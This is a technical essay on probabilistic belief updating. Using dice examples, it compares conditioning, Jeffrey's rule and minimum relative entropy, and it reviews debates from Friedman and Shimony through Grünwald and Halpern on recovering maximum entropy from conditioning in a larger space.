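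Averaging conditional distributions can give a different result from minimising relative entropy. A smudged note about a throw of a fair die could say either "odd" or "at most three", and a person gives each reading probability 1/2. If she would condition on whichever reading she knew to be correct, she should average the two results, which gives 1/3 each to faces 1 and 3 and 1/6 each to faces 2 and 5. But she might use only the constraints that "odd" and "at most three" each have probability at least 1/2 and that faces 4 and 6 have probability zero. Minimising relative entropy under these constraints gives 1/4 to each of faces 1, 2, 3 and 5. The relative entropy of this distribution from the fair-die distribution is 0.405, compared with 0.462 for the averaged distribution.

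The averaged distribution is the sensible answer, because faces 1 and 3 fit both readings. She can also get it by minimising relative entropy if she treats each pair of a reading and a face as a possibility, makes the faces equally probable under each reading, and requires each reading to have probability 1/2. So Wagner's argument is an objection to applying the method to a summary of the evidence, not to the method itself. As with the jelly bean, the person using the method has to know what belongs in the constraint.

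The new cell probabilities need as much care as rigidity does. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains either strain A or strain B. A certain characteristic is present in any given part of a sample with probability 0.75 if the strain is A and 1 if it is B. The strain is in fact B, and Freya initially gives each strain probability 1/2. She inspects forty parts with a poor instrument, each time becoming 70% sure that the characteristic is present. Although each observation correctly favours the characteristic's presence, Jeffrey's rule raises her probability for strain A to 0.99. Even if she had started at 0.99 for strain B, two such observations would have raised her probability for A to 0.47.

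A single observation shows the problem. Before it, her probability that the characteristic is present is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, and the observation lowers this to 0.7. Only strain A can lack the characteristic, so the 0.3 she gives to absence all goes to A. A also gets 0.7 × 0.375/0.875 = 0.3 from the case where the characteristic is present, for a total of 0.6.

Two papers on a separate property of Jeffrey's rule help explain why repetition makes matters worse. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) considers someone who has a record of observations and wants to infer the unknown distribution of their causes. It proves that each application of the rule lowers or leaves unchanged the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the frequencies she predicts, whereas Williams's result concerns the distance from posterior to prior. In Freya's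 case, the relative entropy between (0.7, 0.3) and her predictions is 0.106 at the start and 0.072 after one update, and it keeps falling as she approaches strain A, which predicts 0.75. That would be the right direction if 70% of the parts had shown the characteristic, but her 0.7 measures how sure she is about each part.

She could instead treat 0.7 and 0.3 as the strength with which each observation favours presence over absence, following the rule for uncertain evidence associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each observation then multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3)/0.7, or 6/7, and after forty of them she gives B a probability of 0.998. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) compares the two rules in general. Pearl's rule raises the average weight that the person's predictions give to the evidence, which goes from 0.650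 to 0.654 in Freya's first step. It need not bring her predictions closer to the evidence in relative entropy, which here rises from 0.106 to 0.123. Jeffrey's rule does bring them closer in relative entropy, but it need not raise the average weight.

Trpin concludes that a person in Freya's position should not use Jeffrey's rule. It seems better supported to say only that she should not use 0.7 in the rule just because the instrument indicates it. The rule requires her probability for the characteristic after she has taken everything into account, including her earlier expectation of 0.875. An instrument that mildly favours presence should have raised that figure to about 0.94. Minimising relative entropy with 0.7 as the constraint would be the same mistake.

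### When there is a closest distribution

The proofs for events and partitions identify the distribution that minimises relative entropy, but other constraints require a proof that one exists. With finitely many possibilities, a minimum exists if the set of distributions that meet the constraint is closed (it contains its boundary) and convex (any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set), and at least one distribution in the set has finite relative entropy from the prior.

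Closedness and finiteness ensure that some distribution attains the lowest value. Convexity ensures that only one does. If P1 and P2 were different minima and M the distribution halfway between them, then

D(M, Q) = ½ D(P1, Q) + ½ D(P2, Q) − ½ D(P1, M) − ½ D(P2, M).

The last two terms are positive, so M would be closer to the prior than P1 or P2, and neither would be a minimum.

When the possibilities are finite in number, every constraint that fixes an average meets the first two conditions. Less precise information may not meet them. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Minimum Distance Belief Updating with General Information*, treat information as any set of distributions the person considers relevant, including ranges such as "between ten and twenty percent" and comparisons such as "A is more likely than B". If someone who believes a die is fair learns that the probability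 of a six is between 0.2 and 0.3 inclusive, minimising relative entropy gives a six a probability of 0.2, the value in that range closest to her prior, and each other face 0.16. If she learns instead that the probability is greater than 0.2, there is no minimum, because for any value she chooses there is another closer to 0.2.

Minimising relative entropy can produce a tie if the set of allowed distributions is not convex. Suppose we learn that the die is loaded so that either "odd" or "even" has probability 0.9, but not which. The two closest distributions both have relative entropy 0.368 to the fair die, so the method does not select one. The set is not convex because the average of the two is the fair die, which we have ruled out.

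Neither conditioning nor minimising relative entropy can give positive probability to a possibility that had none, so both fail when the evidence has prior probability zero. Suppose someone is certain that a die landed odd, and then learns that it shows a four. Every distribution compatible with this evidence has infinite relative entropy from her current one, and conditioning would require dividing zero by zero.

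With infinitely many possibilities, a constraint on an average can also leave relative entropy with no minimum. Suppose the prior for a quantity x is the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the constraint is that x³ has mean 1. Moving a small share of the probability to a second bell curve far to the right satisfies the constraint. If the second curve is centred at 10, the share needed is 1/1030 and the relative entropy is at most 0.049. If it is centred at 100, the share is about one in a million and the relative entropy is at most 0.005. Moving the second curve further out brings the relative entropy as close to zero as one likes, but it never reaches zero. The exponential formula gives no solution either, because e^(λx³) grows too fast to have a finite average under the bell curve. The Hungarian information theorist Imre Csiszár had proved in 1975 that a minimum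 exists for convex sets of distributions that are closed in a suitable sense, but the constraint on x³ does not define such a set.

### Adding constraints one at a time

Williams's equation D(P, Q) = D(P, Q_E) − log Q(E) is a case of a more general identity. Let the constraint fix one or more averages, and let P* be the closest distribution to the prior Q that satisfies it. Mathematicians call such a set of distributions affine, because it contains the whole straight line through any two of its members, as far as the probabilities remain non-negative. Then every P that satisfies the constraint obeys

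D(P, Q) = D(P, P*) + D(P*, Q).

When the constraint fixes a single average, the earlier proof that the exponential solution maximises entropy still works with any prior Q in place of the uniform one. The average of log [P*(x)/Q(x)] is the same under P* and under any P that satisfies the constraint. It equals D(P*, Q) under P* and D(P, Q) − D(P, P*) under P, so D(P, Q) = D(P, P*) + D(P*, Q). When the constraint is P(E) = 1 for an event E, P* is Q_E and D(P*, Q) is −log Q(E), which gives Williams's equation.

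If the constraint is convex but not affine, the left side is at least as large as the right. For example, when the constraint is "odd has probability 0.9 or more", P* is the die after the glimpse. If P is the die that is certain to land odd, D(P, Q) is 0.693, while D(P, P*) + D(P*, Q) is 0.105 + 0.368 = 0.473.

The identity applies when a person learns a series of facts, each of which adds to the ones before. Suppose she has a uniform prior Q over the faces of a die and moves to P* on learning that the mean is 4.5. She later learns that "odd" also has probability 1/2. Among distributions P that satisfy both constraints, D(P, Q) and D(P, P*) differ by the fixed amount D(P*, Q), so the one closest to Q is also the one closest to P*. Whether she learns the two facts in stages or together, she ends with 0.058 for each of faces 1 and 2, 0.134 for each of 3 and 4, and 0.308 for each of 5 and 6.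 The relative entropy is 0.178 for the first step and 0.019 for the second, which add up to the 0.197 for moving there directly.

When we condition in successive steps, the relative entropies of the steps add up to that of conditioning once on the final result. For a fair die, learning that the face is odd gives a relative entropy of log 2. Learning next that it is a three or a five adds log 1.5, and learning that it is a five adds another log 2. The total is log 6, the same as for learning "five" at once.

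In an infinite series of ever stronger constraints, the total relative entropy from the prior can only rise. If it is bounded, the later steps must become arbitrarily small, so the posteriors converge. If it is unbounded, they need not converge to any distribution with finite relative entropy from the prior. For example, when a person learns the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, each digit adds log 2 to the total. She could not learn the number exactly at any finite total, because every exact value had prior probability zero.

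All of this requires her to keep the earlier constraints. Of the two people who accepted a mean of 4.5, the one who had already had the glimpse lowered her probability for "odd" from 0.9 to 0.83. The mean replaced her earlier constraint instead of being added to it, and the order of the news then matters. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, discusses when to process such constraints in sequence and when to process them together.

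### Other distances with the same answers

In 1976 S. J. May and the philosopher William Harper found that other measures of the change from prior to posterior, besides relative entropy, also lead to Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell showed that the rule minimises the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, and the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences. They also asked when the rule comes from conditioning in a larger space.

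One short proof covers all of these. Let f be a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0, and define the f-divergence of P from Q as

D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

Relative entropy is the case f(t) = t log t. The function (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared distance, which is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q, while (√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance and |t − 1| gives total variation. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, according to which lumping possibilities together never increases an f-divergence. Within a cell Ek, the average of P(x)/Q(x), weighted by the prior, is P(Ek)/Q(Ek). Since f is convex, its average value over the cell is at least its value at that average. Adding up the cells gives, for every P whose cell probabilities are qk,

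D_f(P, Q) ≥ Σ Q(Ek) f(qk/Q(Ek)).

Everything on the right side is already fixed. Jeffrey's posterior attains this value because it multiplies every probability in a cell by the same factor, so P(x)/Q(x) is constant there. If f is strictly convex, no other distribution attains it. Conditioning is the case where one cell has probability 1 and the other has 0, and the argument covers it whenever f(0) is finite.

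Without strict curvature, the closest distribution to the prior may not be unique. For a fair die that landed odd, every posterior that gives each odd face at least 1/6 minimises total variation distance from the prior. Both the conditioned die and one with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the odd faces meet this condition. Relative entropy with its arguments reversed, D(Q, P), corresponds to f(t) = −log t. Minimising it yields Jeffrey's rule when every cell keeps some probability, but it does not yield conditioning, because ruling out a cell makes its value infinite for every candidate.

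These measures separate when the news is an average. For a fair die with a mean of 4.5, the closest distributions are as follows:

| Face | Chi-squared | Relative entropy | Hellinger | Reversed relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
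| 6 | 0.310 | 0.347 | 0.369 | 0.392 |

Someone who uses the chi-squared distance gives a one less than half the probability that someone who uses relative entropy does, though the two methods agree when the new information is an event or a set of new probabilities for a partition. Their difference grows with the mean. The chi-squared probabilities lie on a straight line, which reaches zero at face 1 when the mean is about 4.67. For any higher mean, the chi-squared distance rules out a one altogether, which learning the mean does not justify. Minimising relative entropy gives a face zero probability only when the constraint requires it.

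The chi-squared distance also lacks the additive identity. If a person updating with it learns at once that the mean is 4.5 and that "odd" has probability 1/2, she gives a six probability 0.292. If she learns the mean first and then takes both facts together, she gives it 0.276. This is a reason to prefer relative entropy, but it rests on constraints on averages and the requirement that updating in stages give the same result as updating all at once, not on agreement with conditioning.

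Minimising some reasonable-looking distances does not give the same result as conditioning. Suppose three possibilities have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence excludes the one with 0.2. Conditioning gives 0.625 and 0.375. Minimising the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, gives 0.6 and 0.4, because it divides the lost 0.2 equally instead of proportionally. The Euclidean result also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Splitting the first possibility into two with probability 0.25 each raises its total from 0.6 to 0.633. The two methods agree for a fair die, because equal and proportional shares are the same when the prior is uniform.

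A serious argument does lead to Euclidean distance. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that a person should minimise the inaccuracy of her beliefs, using a measure based on squared differences. When the evidence is certain, they derive conditioning. When it is uncertain, they find that Jeffrey's rule violates the norm unless one assumes rigidity. The rule that replaces it adds the same amount to every possibility in a cell, as long as none becomes negative. If the two possibilities at 0.5 and 0.3 must together rise to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule makes them 0.5625 and 0.3375, and the alternative makes them 0.55 and 0.35.

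Someone who finds Jeffrey's answer more plausible can count this against their way of measuring inaccuracy. But a person who relies on relative entropy cannot simply cite the derivation of Jeffrey's rule, because the dispute is about rigidity, which follows from her choice of distance.

Dominiak and colleagues leave the choice of distance open. In their model, a person moves to the distribution in the information set that is closest to her prior by her own measure of distance, and they ask what her choices must look like for this description to fit. On this approach the distance describes the person, much as her prior does, so two people with the same prior and the same news may reach different beliefs without either having made a mistake.

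In 1981 van Fraassen gave three reasons for thinking that minimising relative entropy is the correct general principle. It agrees with conditioning when a person learns an event, it agrees with Jeffrey's rule in the candlelight cases, and it keeps her from jumping to conclusions that her experience does not warrant, provided that the formula really measures information. Minimising any f-divergence with a strictly convex f and a finite f(0) also agrees with both rules, so the case for relative entropy depends on the third reason. Van Fraassen thought the proviso was the least secure part of that reason. The arguments for the formula start from general requirements on any measure of information, and he observed that not everyone finds those requirements equally modest.

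## Attempts to recover maximum entropy from conditioning in a larger space, 1971 to 2025

Williams's proof makes conditioning a special case of minimum relative entropy updating. Several philosophers and physicists have tried to do the reverse and derive minimum relative entropy updating from conditioning. News such as "the mean is 4.5" is not an event among the six faces of a die, so a person cannot condition on it in that space. She can condition on receiving the news in a larger space, where each possibility specifies both a face and the message she receives. If the result always agreed with minimum relative entropy updating, conditioning would be the basic rule, and minimum relative entropy updating would be a shortcut that avoids working out the larger space.

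The axioms of probability constrain conditioning in such a larger space. Suppose a person is about to receive one of several messages from a friend. Her current probability for any proposition must equal the average of the probabilities she would give it after each message, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is. For example, if she now gives probability 1/6 to a die landing six, she cannot also expect every possible message to raise that probability.

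### Friedman and Shimony's theorem

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that maximum entropy violates this requirement in all but a trivial case. Suppose a person has a uniform prior over the faces of a die, and a friend will tell her the mean, after which she will adopt the maximum entropy distribution with that mean. Her prior gives faces 1 and 6 a combined probability of 1/3. A mean of 4.5 raises this to 0.40, and so does a mean of 2.5, because it gives the same probabilities in reverse order. A mean of 5 raises it to 0.50.

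Any announcement other than 3.5 makes "1 or 6" more probable than the 1/3 she started with. The maximum entropy probabilities are proportional to e^(λi), where i is the number on the face. Measured from the centre of the die, 3.5, the three pairs of opposite faces have weights

- 1 and 6: e^(2.5λ) + e^(−2.5λ)
- 2 and 5: e^(1.5λ) + e^(−1.5λ)
- 3 and 4: e^(0.5λ) + e^(−0.5λ).

Unless λ is zero, the outer pair, 1 and 6, has the largest weight and so a probability above 1/3. Before the announcement she gives "1 or 6" a probability of exactly 1/3, and this must be the average of the probabilities she might give it afterwards. Since none of those can be below 1/3, she must be certain beforehand that she will still give it 1/3. This means she must be certain that her friend will say 3.5.

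A more general proof uses convexity. For any number x, let g(x) be the average of e^(λx)/Z(λ) over all the messages she might receive, weighted by their prior probabilities. Her prior requires g(1) = g(2) = … = g(6) = 1/6. The second derivative of g is the average of λ² e^(λx)/Z(λ), which is positive unless she is certain that λ is zero. A function with a positive second derivative can take the same value at most twice, so g cannot equal 1/6 at six points.

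The 1971 paper assumed that one of the possible values equals their average, which is not true of an ordinary die, whose faces average 3.5. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed the assumption with the convexity argument, which needs only three distinct values. He also suggested renumbering the six as a nine, so that the average is 4. Announcing any mean other than 4 would then lower the probability of a four.

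The prior need not be uniform either, because the prior probability q_i appears as a factor on both sides of each equation and cancels. The theorem fails if the constrained quantity takes only two distinct values. Its mean then fixes the probabilities of a two-cell partition, so the update is a case of Jeffrey's rule, and the updated probabilities can average to the prior.

Friedman and Shimony had physics in mind, where the values are the energies of a system's possible states and λ = 0 corresponds to infinite temperature. Someone who knows only the energies would have to be certain, before measuring anything, that the system is infinitely hot.

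### Replies from Hobson and others

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, took the result as proof of consistency. They noted that, on the background information alone, the expected value is the plain average of the possible values. That is correct about the person's present beliefs, but the theorem concerns what she may learn later. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, still described the problem as a "difficulty verging on inconsistency".

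The physicist Arthur Hobson argued in 1972 that the conclusion was reasonable. He reached it differently, by applying maximum entropy to whole runs of trials, assuming that the data do not link one trial to another. The long-run average of a die is then 3.5 with probability one. Hobson admitted that this looks absurd, since a description of a die should not settle how it will behave over a million throws. He answered that inductive predictions are "only the best predictions possible on the basis of the given data". If the die turns out to be heavily weighted, the prediction was wrong because the data omitted the weighting.

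Shimony objected that the data do not omit the die's centre of mass in the relevant sense. Anyone who knows that the object is a cube with spots knows that its centre of mass lies somewhere inside. If it lies closer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often. Being certain of a long-run average of 3.5 therefore means giving probability zero to nearly every position the centre of mass could have. Someone ignorant of the position has no ground for that, and Jaynes's approach was meant to acknowledge ignorance. Friedman and Shimony's theorem does not assume unlinked trials, so it would not have helped Hobson to reply that throws of the same die are linked.

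Shimony's objection seems decisive against Hobson. The best prediction of the long-run average may well be 3.5, but a best prediction need not have probability one. Shimony also pointed out that a lack of data about a link between trials does not rule one out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied a family of rules for inductive reasoning, had rejected the rule that makes trials independent in this way because it prevents learning from experience.

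Williams's 1980 derivation suggests another reply, because it does not require the prior to give the constraint a probability. If the messages have no probabilities, we cannot average over them, so the theorem does not apply. It is plausible that unexpected messages have no prior probabilities, since nobody has a prior opinion about every remark she might hear.

It is less plausible when she knows what to expect. Suppose she knows that her friend will announce tomorrow that the mean is either 2.5 or 4.5. Her probability for "1 or 6" is 1/3 today, and she can work out that it will be 0.40 tomorrow whichever he says. She will sell a ticket that pays $100 on "1 or 6" for $34 today and pay up to $40 to buy it back tomorrow. She might try to avoid the loss by adopting the average of the two posteriors now, which gives "1 or 6" 0.40. But minimising relative entropy from that new prior would take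 her to 0.46 when she hears either announcement, so she would have the same problem.

### Conditioning on a long run of rolls

A different line of work starts from a specific larger space, in which each possibility is a whole run of rolls. The person gives every run the same probability, learns that the run's average was 5, discards the runs with other averages, and works out how likely each face is on, say, the first roll. With two rolls, the remaining runs are 4 then 6, 5 then 5, and 6 then 4, so the first roll is equally likely to be a 4, 5 or 6. Longer runs give the following probabilities.

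| Face | 2 rolls | 4 rolls | 10 rolls | Limit for long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.478 |

The last column is the maximum entropy distribution for a mean of 5. It is exponential because the total is fixed. In ten rolls that add up to 50, a six on the first roll leaves 44 for the other nine, which can happen in 39,303 ways. A five leaves 45, which can happen in 22,825 ways, so a six is 1.72 times as likely as a five. A five is 1.83 times as likely as a four. As the number of rolls grows with the mean held at 5, these ratios all approach about 1.88, so the probabilities grow exponentially from face to face.

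The information theorists Jan Van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved a theorem of this kind in 1981, and Csiszár generalised it in 1984. The result covers non-uniform priors and constraints other than averages. *Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict* (Bickel 2015) gives a general form. If we draw a long series independently from a prior and condition on its frequencies falling within a closed, convex set of distributions that meets some further technical conditions, the distribution of a single draw approaches the member of the set with the smallest relative entropy from the prior. Statisticians call this the Gibbs conditioning principle.

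In 1985 Skyrms used earlier results by the statistician Per Martin-Löf to argue that maximum entropy inference is a special case of conditioning. Williams had proposed the reverse, that conditioning is a special case of maximum entropy inference. Grünwald and Halpern, who are otherwise critical of minimum relative entropy, accept that it gives very nearly the same result as conditioning when the message reports the average of a large sample.

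Like Jaynes's counting argument, these theorems apply to a roll within the run whose average the person has learned, not to the next roll. Suppose a friend throws ten fair dice under a cloth and truthfully reports that they add up to 50. Before uncovering one of them, the person should give probability 0.46 to its being a six, but she should still give probability 1/6 to a six on an eleventh die thrown afterward.

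*putting in the numbers*, a LessWrong post, describes a procedure that does produce maximum entropy frequencies. Someone rolls a three-sided die 1,000 times, discards the results if their average is not close to 2.5, and repeats this until it is. In the run that is kept, a three comes up about five times as often as a one, even though the die is fair and will remain so.

Skyrms's space can cover a future roll only if that roll belongs to the run whose average the person learns. To know the average of a run that includes future rolls, her informant would need to know how the die is weighted. But if she gives every possible run the same probability, she is certain that the die is not weighted. She then gives an average of 5 or more in a hundred rolls a probability of less than one in a billion billion. Being told that the average is that high should make her doubt her assumptions about the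 die, but she cannot express that doubt in the larger space.

Bickel uses imaginary draws to solve a different problem, in which a decision maker becomes convinced that her prior should lie in the range spanned by several experts' opinions. Bickel imagines many independent draws from her old prior and conditions on their frequencies falling in that range. The draws are only a mathematical device, so their number can grow without new data. The method leaves her prior alone if it was already in the range, and it gives the same result whether she revises the prior before or after taking in ordinary data. These properties are a respectable reason to use the method, but the construction does not justify treating the experts' opinions as a report about imaginary draws.

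### Seidenfeld's objection and Yu's defence

In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used Friedman and Shimony's theorem against Skyrms, arguing that conditioning and maximum entropy agree only in a degenerate probability model, in which the person is practically certain beforehand that the average will be the one she already expects. Skyrms's space is such a model, because the average of an endless run of independent fair rolls is 3.5 with probability one. Seidenfeld also considered Jaynes's own reading of the die problem, in which the average of past throws becomes the expected value of the next. He proved that on this reading no exchangeable model, meaning one in which the order of the throws does not matter, yields the maximum entropy probabilities.

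Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, defends Skyrms with two arguments. One is that probability one is not absolute certainty when there are infinitely many possibilities. An infinite sequence of rolls averaging 5 has probability zero, but it is still possible, and a person can condition on it by taking limits. She conditions on the average of N rolls being within a small margin of 5, lets N go to infinity, and then shrinks the margin to zero. On this view, a person who thinks all faces equally likely will naturally have a prior concentrated on a mean of 3.5, and she can still change her mind when she hears that the mean is 5.

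This shows that the update is mathematically possible, but it does not answer Shimony's point about the centre of mass. A person with this prior would bet at any odds that the long-run average lies between 3.49 and 3.51, even though she knows nothing about how the die was made.

Yu also argues that every larger space has the same problem. The prior over the faces, the updating rule that conditioning should match, and the prior over messages constrain one another, so fixing any two restricts the third. Yu illustrates this with a deliberately arbitrary rule that divides all the probability between the two whole numbers on either side of the announced mean, so that "the mean is 4.5" gives 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each. Requiring conditioning to match this rule also restricts the prior over messages. Yu considers such restrictions the same in kind as the one that Friedman and Shimony found.

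But the two rules seem to differ in an important way, because conditioning can match the arbitrary rule even when the person is unsure what the friend will say. It does so if, for example, the friend announces 1.5, 3, 4 or 5.5 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Conditioning matches maximum entropy only if she is certain that the message will give her no information.

Yu also considers a larger space with a uniform distribution over all the ways a die could be weighted, like the one used earlier for a die with faces 0, 1 and 2. This prior again gives each face a probability of 1/6, but it gives a probability of about 6% to a mean of 4.5 or more. Learning that the mean is 5 changes the probabilities of faces 1 to 6 to 0.04, 0.05, 0.067, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.543, whereas maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 0.478. The answer from the weighted dice also applies to the next roll, and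 a person who starts from this space learns from the rolls she sees. The answer depends on the choice of a uniform distribution over weightings, which is open to dispute, but she can at least assess that choice by thinking about dice.

Critics of Skyrms might want a uniform prior over the announced mean instead. Yu replies that this would force them to give up either the uniform prior over faces or any stable connection with maximum entropy. They might also need unrelated formulas for news about the mean and news about the variance, whereas maximum entropy handles both the same way. These are fair criticisms of a uniform prior over messages, but they do not apply to someone who derives her prior over messages from her beliefs about the die and her informant.

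Yu concludes that the critics must either stop relying on the theorem or accept that conditioning cannot handle information that is not an event in the original space. The second alternative is too strong. Conditioning needs assumptions about what the informant might have said and when, and these are often hard to supply. But a person who knows them can condition and get a definite answer, which may differ from the maximum entropy answer.

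### The jailer's protocol

The earlier example of the friend who preferred saying "at most three" to saying "odd" showed that the protocol matters even when the news is an event. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the puzzle of three prisoners, A, B and C, two of whom will be executed. A does not know which two, so he gives himself a 2/3 chance of dying. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer says "B". If A conditions on the fact that B will die, his chance of dying falls to 1/2. But it would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had said "C". A probability that falls whatever the message is violates the averaging requirement in Friedman and Shimony's theorem.

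To get the right answer, A needs the jailer's protocol. If C is the one who will live, the jailer has to say "B". If B will live, he has to say "C". If A will live, he can say either, and A must judge how likely he is to choose "B". Call this probability r. After hearing "B", A's chance of living is

(1/3 × r) / (1/3 × r + 1/3 × 1) = r / (1 + r).

If the jailer chooses at random, r is 1/2 and A's chance of living remains 1/3. If he always says "B" when he can, r is 1 and the chance is 1/2, so A's simple calculation was right, but hearing "C" would have meant that A was certain to die. If the jailer avoids saying "B" when he can, r is 0, and hearing "B" means that A will die.

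The simple calculation works under a condition that statisticians call *coarsening at random*. A message such as "odd" is a coarsening of the exact face because it gives only part of the result. The condition requires the message to be equally probable in every possibility compatible with it. A friend who tosses a coin to decide whether to report "odd or even" or "high or low" meets the condition, because she says "odd" with probability 1/2 whichever odd face has come up. The friend who prefers "at most three" does not, because she always says "odd" after a five and never after a one or a three.

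Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is hard to meet. It holds for every prior only if no two messages could be sent in the same circumstances, as when a friend always reports "odd" or "even". If there are only two possible messages and they overlap, as "B will die" and "C will die" do, the condition cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability zero or one. With three overlapping messages it can hold. For example, a friend might divide the faces of a die into 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, then randomly pick one of the two pairs that did not come up and name it. Each message then has probability 1/2 in every case where it is true, and conditioning on the remaining faces gives the right result.

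Always working in the larger space would avoid the problem, but that space can be very large and hard to specify in advance. Tracking which of 100 people have a disease already involves 2^100 possibilities, before adding the messages that informants might have sent. In many cases nobody could list those messages beforehand. In van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, headquarters radios a conditional probability to a lost soldier, who could hardly have known what else they might have said. Grove and Halpern built a larger space for this problem in 1997, and conditioning in it does not agree with minimum relative entropy.

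### Messages about probabilities

Grünwald and Halpern then ask the same question about messages that report probabilities. They assume that the messages are accurate, so that if one reports that "odd" has probability 0.9, "odd" has probability 0.9 given that message. They find a counterpart to coarsening at random for messages that give probabilities for the cells of a partition. Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer exactly when the message is equally probable in every possibility within the same cell, though its probability may differ between cells.

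This requirement is demanding, but a person can meet it without knowing beforehand what she will hear. Suppose the message will be either "odd has probability 0.9" or "odd has probability 0.1", with equal chances, and that once it is settled whether the face is odd or even, the message doesn't depend on which face came up. The average probability of "odd" is then 1/2, as in the prior, and the faces within each cell remain equally likely, so conditioning on either message agrees with Jeffrey's rule. Grünwald and Halpern prove that such a model exists for any set of messages about the same partition and any distribution over those messages, as long as the messages give every cell some probability. But the prior over the faces must be the average of the distributions that the messages lead to, weighted by the messages' probabilities.

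They found no such condition for minimum relative entropy when messages give the probabilities of overlapping events. For example, one message could give "odd" and "at most three" a probability of 0.8 each, and the other could give them 0.2 each. For the first message, minimising relative entropy from a fair die gives a probability of 0.682 to faces 1 and 3 together, 0.118 each to faces 2 and 5, and 0.082 to faces 4 and 6 together. For the second message, the first and last figures are swapped.

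The proposition that "odd" and "at most three" are either both true or both false covers faces 1, 3, 4 and 6. Its prior probability is 2/3, and minimum relative entropy raises it to 0.76 after either message. Under conditioning, the prior must equal the average of the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the messages. That average is 0.76 however the person divides her probability between the messages, so no larger space can make conditioning agree with minimum relative entropy for both.

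Grünwald and Halpern's theorem for two messages allows an exception when each message is what they call Jeffrey-like, meaning that one of its two numbers already follows from the other. For example, if someone learns only that "odd" has probability 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives "at most three" a probability of 0.6, so adding "and 'at most three' has probability 0.6" changes nothing. With more than two messages, a few other cases may work, but the working ways of dividing probability between the messages form a set of measure zero, so a division chosen at random would almost certainly fail.

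Seidenfeld had proved a similar result for messages that give a conditional probability. Grünwald and Halpern add that the failure arises even for very simple messages. They suggest that ignoring the extra information is often better than applying any of the three rules to the small space. In the prisoner's case, ignoring it gives the right answer if the jailer chooses at random.

### One message or all of them

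A theorem in Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) seems at first to contradict all this. They proved that a change from a prior Q to a posterior P can be represented as conditioning on an event in some larger space if and only if there is a number B such that P(A) is at most B × Q(A) for every proposition A. With finitely many possibilities, such a number exists whenever the posterior gives no probability to anything the prior ruled out. Every minimum relative entropy update of the probabilities for a die roll can therefore be represented as conditioning in some larger space.

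The construction is short. Let E be a message that the person receives with probability P(x)/(B × Q(x)) when x is the case. Then E has probability 1/B overall, and the probability of x given E is

Q(x) × P(x)/(B × Q(x)) ÷ (1/B) = P(x).

For a die with an announced mean of 5, the smallest possible B is 0.478 ÷ (1/6), or 2.87. The friend must then say "the mean is 5" with probability 1 if the die landed on six, 0.53 if it landed on five, 0.28 if four, 0.15 if three, 0.08 if two and 0.04 if one. If the person believes that her friend behaves like this, conditioning on the message gives her exactly the maximum entropy probabilities.

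This is a strange way for a friend to behave, because whether he reports the mean depends on how a particular throw has landed. It also affects what she should believe if he does not send the message, which happens with probability 0.65. He always sends it after a six, so his silence rules out a six, and the remaining distribution has a mean of 2.70. If he announced "the mean is 2.70" instead of keeping silent, maximum entropy would give a six a probability of about 0.07, while conditioning would give it zero.

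When there are infinitely many possibilities, even a single update can fail to meet the condition. Suppose the prior is the standard normal distribution and the constraint is that the mean is 1. Minimising relative entropy moves the distribution one unit to the right. The ratio of the new density to the old is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit, so no bound B is large enough.

Grünwald and Halpern distinguish their question from Diaconis and Zabell's, which is whether some larger space fits a given change of belief. They instead fix the larger space and ask when the simple rule agrees with conditioning in that space. *Superconditioning* (2024) draws a related distinction between conditioning that takes a single proposition as input and conditioning that takes a whole partition and tells the person what to believe on learning whichever of its propositions is true.

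The form that uses a partition is the stricter test of an updating rule. If a rule assigns a posterior to each of several messages, all the posteriors can come from conditioning in one larger space exactly when the prior is a weighted average of them, with a positive weight for each message. This condition is necessary because conditioning on a partition makes the prior the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the messages. It is sufficient because one can use the weights as those probabilities and draw the face from the posterior for the message received. Jeffrey's rule for a fixed partition can pass this test with many different messages, but maximum entropy for announced means passes only if the announced mean is certain to be the one already expected.

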